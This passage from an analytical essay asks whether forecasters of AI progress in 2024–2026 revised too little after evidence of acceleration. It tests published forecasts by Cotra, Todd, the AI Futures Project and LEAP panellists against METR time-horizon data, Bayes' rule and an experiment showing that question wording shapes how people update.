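The main weakness of this step is that forecasters may not accept the imaginary setting. If they doubt that anyone could know the hazard, they may mix the stated number with their own guess. The observer can check for this with the earlier test for distrust, which makes a result rarer while keeping its likelihood ratio the same. People may also reason more carefully about an imaginary surge than about a real one, so a forecaster who passes could still be conservative about AGI, where nothing on the page reminds them of the hazard.

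### Choose the wording with care

The wording of a question can decide whether a forecaster seems to underreact or overreact. Fan and colleagues (*Econometrica*, July 2026) gave people the same information and asked them two different questions about it. According to the working paper, the 279 participants in the main experiment considered an imaginary firm that was either good or bad. Its monthly stock price growth averaged 100 if it was good and 0 if it was bad, with random variation around each average. Participants knew all this and how common good firms were, and then saw one month's growth.

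One question asked for the probability that the firm was good, and the other for the growth they expected next month. The correct answers are the same number. Someone who gives the firm a 40% chance of being good should expect growth of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0, which is 40. Their answers were far apart:

| Question | Average revision | Share of answers that underreacted | Share that overreacted |
|---|---|---|---|
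| Probability that the firm is good | 14.3 | 61% | 24% |
| Expected growth next month | 32.7 | 40% | 54% |
| Correct answer to either | 23.3 | | |

People used different shortcuts for the two questions. When they gave a probability, 30% of answers repeated the starting probability. When they forecast growth, 20% of answers were exactly 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if the news had settled the matter, and another 12% repeated the latest month's figure.

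The bias changed with the form of the answer. In one version, with 60 participants, the forecast question asked for the probability that the firm's revenue would rise, given that a good firm's revenue always rose and a bad firm's never did. The average revision fell to 13.6, about the same as for the question about the firm's type and well below the correct 23.1. In another version, with 86 participants, the question about the firm's type asked for its expected long-run profit instead of a probability. The average revision rose to 31.0, above the correct 23.9. People also overreacted less when they estimated a past month's growth than when they forecast a future month's.

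An AGI forecaster faces the same two kinds of question. "What is the probability that the surge is a lasting regime?" is about a hidden state, and "How long a task will AI complete next year?" is about a future quantity. A person with both of these ordinary biases would look conservative on the first and too excitable on the second. Their large revisions to short-range forecasts and small revisions to the probability of a lasting regime could then be mistaken for rational doubt about persistence. To compare short and long ranges, an observer should therefore ask for the same kind of number at every range, such as the probability that growth is still fast in a given quarter.

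Asking only for probabilities makes the answers comparable, but probably makes every answer too cautious, as in the version with the question about revenue. So the observer should ask a group of forecasters the same questions and compare their answers with Bayes' rule and with each other, to find those who underreact more than the rest. If the whole group underreacts by a similar amount, the wording may be the cause.

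The gap also suggests that people may have no explicit model linking their answers. In one version of the experiment, 100 participants could still see their probability on the screen when they forecast growth and could have copied it, yet the average revision was 10.1 for the probability and 29.8 for the forecast. In the main experiment, people's tendencies to overreact on the two questions were only weakly correlated, at 0.12. Tony Fan, who led the study, argues in Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information* that researchers have to understand how people represent a problem to themselves before they can understand biased reactions outside the laboratory.

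Conservatism is hard to define for forecasters who make up a hazard only when asked. An observer can identify them by asking for the same belief in several forms. Someone who thinks a burst has a 20% chance of ending each quarter should also say that bursts last 15 months on average and that 41% last more than a year. If they instead say that a typical burst lasts three years, or give a very different hazard a month later, the observer has no stable belief to compare their revisions with.

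Asking more questions may help such forecasters form a model. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* presents conditional questions as a way to make vague models more legible. But a forecaster who works out a hazard in order to answer may revise differently afterward. The answers would show how they update now, so an observer could not use them to decide why their earlier forecasts moved slowly.

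## Applying the tests to AI forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Few AI forecasters say how long they expect a surge to last, or how much they would revise their forecasts if it lasted. But between 2024 and 2026, several published percentiles, model parameters or detailed reasons, enough to run some of the tests. They all faced a version of the running example. AI ability had grown at a fairly steady rate for years and began to grow faster around 2024, and growth might or might not return to its earlier rate.

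### How much doubt the data left

METR's first time-horizon data, published in March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated rate depended on the starting year of the fit and, for recent years, on the set of tasks. The table also shows what the longest time horizon would be at each rate after a year of growth from that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest measured time horizon at the end of 2025.

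| Line fitted to models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 22 hours | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 49 hours | 89 days | 93 hours |

A forecaster could defend any of these rows. The faster rates came from fewer models and a shorter period. METR had measured how long people take on only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. Changing the tasks had lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

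Later work suggests that estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

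Part of the apparent speed-up may have come from the easy range that Nguyen and Fithian found, between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. The best models passed through it between 2023 and early 2025, when the faster trend was starting. But growth stayed fast afterwards. In the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, a doubling time of just under four months.

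In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compared eight curves on four measures of AI ability. The curves ranged from a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process.

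On three of the four measures, accelerating curves predicted better than a single straight line. The best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. Curves that predict equally well six months ahead can give very different forecasts for 2030.

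The measure that showed no acceleration gives models only five attempts at each problem and no tools. Epoch had just a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a change. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so AI companies can train on them directly. A careful reader in April 2026 could be confident that progress had sped up in those areas and still doubt that it had elsewhere.

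Some analysts also expected the surge to fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used too large a share of AI companies' computing budgets to keep growing so quickly.

### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up recently. She was more uncertain about whether it had sped up than about whether the faster growth would last.

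She had only METR's old tasks to work from. Measured in doublings, 24 hours is about 30% of the way from the 18 hours implied by the rate since 2019 to the 49 hours implied by the rate since 2024. Her 80th percentile of 40 hours gives a similar figure. If the faster rate had a two-in-three chance of taking the horizon past 40 hours, her 20% chance of passing 40 hours implies at most a 30% chance of the faster rate.

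The next month, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

We can check how much of that move the new measurement justified. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's horizon on the new tasks gives about 7 hours for Opus 4.6 at the old rate and 9.7 hours at the faster rate seen since 2024. The measured horizon was 12 hours, which is closer to the faster rate, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The measurement therefore favours the faster rate by a likelihood ratio of only between 1.3 and 2, depending on how one treats the lopsided interval. It should have raised a 30% probability of the faster rate to between 37%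 and 47%.

Cotra went much further. Starting from 12 hours with ten months to go, the old rate leads to 35 hours and the faster one to 130, so her forecast of 100 hours is about 80% of the way between them. If these positions were probabilities, her odds on the faster rate would have risen ninefold. But her forecast was a median, which can move most of the way to the faster trend once that trend seems more likely than not, so her odds may have risen much less.

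She also had other evidence. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. Adding new tasks had also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024. She did not publish her likelihoods, so an observer can't judge whether all this justified a factor of nine. The record contains no evidence that she revised too little.

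Her other forecasts support the same conclusion. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, she predicted a rise from 154 to 169, or about one more year at the recent rate of 15.5 points a year. She therefore accepted the recent pace in full on the index and about a third of the speed-up in METR's time horizon. A general reluctance to revise would have affected both forecasts, while doubt about METR's recent data would affect only the time horizon.

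In January, she gave a 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again. She had no earlier trend to extrapolate for this question, and outsiders can't tell how far her estimate should have moved.

### Todd's forecasts between two trends

Todd explains his own misses in similar terms. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue or the old one would return, and he says his forecasts were "often halfway between the two". A rational forecaster who thought the two trends equally likely would have done the same.

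In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. He predicted AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

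Part of this error was unrelated to persistence. Todd says he had read a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, not realizing that on a logarithmic curve it equals a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who makes this mistake will forecast low scores even if they are certain that the faster trend will last. The mistake is about what the evidence implies, and an observer could correct it by converting the scores to a better scale.

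Todd gave intervals with his formal forecasts. Three of the five outcomes fell inside them, and in the other two cases he had forecast much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts are too few to test calibration, and the same new models had pushed up both of the scores he missed. He reports fixing both mistakes by the end of 2025, after which his forecasts were more accurate. A person with a low updating exponent would correct such errors only gradually, but his own report is the only record of how quickly his beliefs changed.

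In spring 2026, Todd discussed a second speed-up in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two. Todd considered four explanations: the result could be a fluke, Anthropic could have made an unusually large one-off increase in computing power, AI might be learning general skills that make each further improvement easier, or AI might be speeding up Anthropic's own researchers. He thought the first two most plausible, and both imply a burst.

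He named in advance the result that would help decide whether progress had accelerated. Mythos's score on Anthropic's index of benchmarks suggested it would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time. In May, METR estimated that the task length at that success rate was 3 hours 6 minutes. That is about one doubling less, or three to four months of progress at recent rates, so Mythos represented two or three months of progress in two months. On this benchmark it was close to the existing trend, and a Bayesian should have become less confident of a new acceleration.

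Todd also expected something like AGI in three to four years if the existing trends continued and in one to two if they accelerated. With those dates, raising the probability of an acceleration from 30% to 60% would bring the expected date forward by about seven months. He did not publish his probability of an acceleration or say how likely a score of six hours was under each explanation, so his reasoning cannot be checked against Bayes' rule.

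### The AI Futures Project's steps

The AI Futures Project publishes the parameters behind its dates, so an observer can compare its revisions with its stated beliefs. For example, before Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder to mid 2028, he shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the length of task an Automated Coder must complete 80% of the time, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

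By a rough calculation, the date should have come forward by 25 months if the doubling time stays constant. This assumes 2,000 working hours in a year and a current horizon of one hour at 80% success. A horizon of three years of work is then 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at the old doubling time. A horizon of one year is 11 doublings away, which takes 44 months at the new one. In the group's model, doublings can get faster as AI improves, which shortens both waits and the gap between them. Kokotajlo's shift of about 18 months is reasonable for the changes he made.

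Forecasters' parameter estimates could still be conservative. METR's data since 2024 showed 4.1 doublings a year. Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 2.2 doublings a year to 3.0, closing 42% of the gap between his earlier estimate and METR's rate. Lifland shortened his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, closing 25% of his gap. By Muth's formula, closing 42% is optimal if permanent shocks to growth have about 30% of the variance of transitory ones, and closing 25% is optimal if they have about 8%. Both forecasters had already seen much of the data since 2024 when they made their earlier estimates, so a smaller update was justified when they revised them.

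Neither of them has said how variable he thinks underlying growth is, so the test cannot go further. The revisions did not always go in the same direction either, since the group's previous update had moved its dates later. In August the group added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and its dates moved only slightly earlier.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

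The largest revisions followed a single report in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

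The comparison period falls almost entirely within the faster trend that started around 2024. A forecaster who had been deciding between the old rate and that faster one now had evidence of a third rate, faster than either. Todd says he had not put enough weight on this possibility. A forecast that mixes two hypotheses does worst when the outcome lies outside the range between them, as it did here.

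The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

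The range matters to a forecaster because it changes the estimate of AI's contribution. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, a doubling of the pace means that AI alone multiplied it by 2^0.8, or 1.74. If the true pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the same share implies a multiplier of 1.23, about what Todd had estimated in spring from the productivity of Anthropic's researchers.

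Outsiders cannot weigh most of the evidence themselves because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a Bayesian reader has to decide how far to trust METR's judgment of data that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Two readers who trust METR to different degrees can revise their forecasts by very different amounts without either being conservative. The public evidence is also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published two weeks later, describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

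Cotra worked out what the estimate implied for the speed of research labour. AI ability depends on both computing power and algorithms, so algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress on their own. She widened this range to two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Research takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' time, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's best guess for the current speed-up was about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff had reported informally. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

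### Whether a sharp update reveals an earlier mistake

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into an AI-driven pace 1.7 times the historical one. Under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, the probability of a pace that fast by November 2026 had been under 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. After the report, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

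They made the revision partly by applying Bayes' rule, in effect. Their model simulates many possible futures, and they kept only those that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The dates became later when they also required AI to have multiplied the pace of progress by 1.2 in May, because futures that reach 1.7 by November typically rise more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months.

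Besides filtering, the group looked for reasons why the model had been wrong, which is a sensible response under Bayes' rule to a result this improbable. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a model is sound, and that such a result has a 4% chance if the model is sound and a 30% chance if it is not. After seeing the result, the forecaster should be only 55% sure that the model is sound.

However, the 4% was a probability for the true pace, and METR's estimate of that pace has a wide margin of error. An estimate of 1.7 was more likely than a true value of 1.7, because a lower true value could also have produced that estimate. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence against the model than the 4% suggests, and the group's dates should depend partly on how large it thinks METR's error was.

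Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who made a major update because of the report had previously made a mistake. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.) A large revision alone does not show a mistake, because someone who correctly gives a result a 4% chance will still make a large revision one time in 25.

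His more specific point is harder to answer. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its published description of Claude Opus 5.5. AI companies had been saying for months that research was accelerating. By Nordhaus's standard, an efficient forecast already reflects all public information, so a forecaster who trusted those statements should have updated their forecast in September and had less to revise in November.

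Many forecasters had explained beforehand why they did not trust the company's figures. Todd discounted a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with Mythos, because a METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true figure at about 1.6 and expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. When an independent group with access to the data agreed with the staff, the reason for distrust weakened and a large update followed. This fits rational distrust well, but it also fits conservatism if the stated reason was an excuse for a small revision. An observer would need each person's forecast from September to see how far they had moved on the company's figures alone.

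Greenblatt also stated in advance how he would update, as the procedure for questioning forecasters requires. The title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, ends with his promise to "radically shorten" his timelines in that case. By November, Cotra's calculation pointed to about a tenfold speed-up for later models, so an observer can ask whether he made the promised revision. The test would have been much more precise if he had given the date he would forecast under that condition.

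### Superforecasters, experts and the public

The evidence that fits conservatism best comes from large groups. In Todd's scoring, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

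The scoring covers forecast errors but not how forecasters revised their forecasts. The survey of researchers recorded one answer per person, so it can show that their starting beliefs were far off, but not how they responded to later evidence. Todd himself had given the event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

LEAP asked its panellists in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On the scale it used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more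 than one.

No observer knows how much nine months of rapid progress should have moved this number, though the revisions look small. Nobody asked panellists in 2025 what they would forecast in 2026 if progress stayed fast. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, from a lower starting point. One would expect this if they started with a less accurate prior and then responded to the evidence, but it is odd if they were the more conservative group. A level on this scale is a large unit, and the published averages do not show whether the people who moved were those who had expected slow progress.

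The same survey allows a more revealing check because it collected a nearer and a more distant forecast of one measure, the time horizon at 80% success. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table shows each group's median forecast for the end of 2026, its median year for reaching eight hours, and the doubling time each answer implies. The second doubling time assumes that the horizon reaches eight hours in the middle of the median year.

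| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year of eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 89 months |

For 2026, the experts and superforecasters expected almost exactly METR's long-run rate and made no allowance for the faster rate since 2024. Three days before the survey closed, METR's measurement of Mythos, at 3 hours 6 minutes, nearly met their forecasts. A forecaster who gave substantial weight to the faster rate should have expected more than 3.5 hours by December.

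The forecasts of when the horizon will reach eight hours are harder to explain. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 1.5 hours reaches eight hours in August 2027, and at the rate since 2024 it does so in November 2026. Someone unsure which rate will hold should therefore forecast a date between the two. The median expert's date was about three years later. Uncertainty about whether the recent speedup is a burst or a lasting regime can't explain that forecast, unless progress after the burst slows to a pace far below any since 2019.

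There are still innocent explanations for this pattern. Panellists may have expected METR to run out of long tasks, so that nobody could measure an eight-hour horizon even when models had one. The two medians may belong to different people, and a median year can be late if many people think a slowdown is possible. But the pattern also matches the laboratory results of Fan and colleagues, in which people gave inconsistent answers to related questions. The published medians aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but someone with the individual responses could check whether each panellist's two answers imply the same growth, and whether those who expected a slowdown gave a reason for one.

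A forecaster could also defend late dates for AGI itself by accepting the benchmarks but doubting their relevance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap with OpenAI's was growing. Someone who believes this can predict benchmark scores accurately and still expect AGI late. But it does not justify underpredicting benchmark scores, as the median panellist did for the time horizon.

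### Forecasts for 2025 were mostly close

Forecasters did not always underestimate progress. Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest scored forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people had made about a year ahead. Most of these people were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column gives the rise implied by the median forecast as a share of the actual rise.

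| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
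| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

A person who always absorbs half of the evidence would show a share well below 100% in every row. The forecasters anticipated almost all of the rise on two benchmarks and overestimated it on a third. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model raised the scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath to 72% and 24%, which made those two benchmarks easier for later respondents to forecast.

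When forecasts were too low, people gave explanations specific to the question. On Cybench, some had not extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest dangerous hacking ability. On revenue, many extrapolated annual growth of two to three times, but revenue grew nearly fivefold from a corrected starting figure. An updating exponent does not describe these mistaken beliefs about companies.

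In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer one group's AGI dates to the other's, and it was reasonable for both groups to revise their dates slightly after 2025.

### Counting the surge once

The median LEAP panellist, Todd, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all misjudged the same surge, so their late forecasts count as little more than one case. The benchmarks also add few independent cases. Epoch notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely correlated with those on the coding benchmarks, perhaps because one underlying ability drives them all. The release of a better model changed the answers to most of the questions at once.

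Following the same person across different years is the best available substitute for observing more surges. Cotra came third among the 421 people Epoch scored. Her forecasts for 2025 were too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her time-horizon forecast in January 2026 was too low. Someone with a low updating exponent would tend to forecast too little progress in both years, so her record is mild evidence against a fixed habit of underreacting. Her 2025 results also gave her a reason to be cautious in January 2026, because most of her benchmark forecasts had been too high.

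Most other forecasters have no such record. LEAP began in June 2025, when the faster trend was already more than a year old, and its panellists have never forecast through a slowdown. Until AI progress slows, or the panel publishes matched individual forecasts on questions that resolve in different years, an observer cannot tell which panellists would revise too little after a slowdown.
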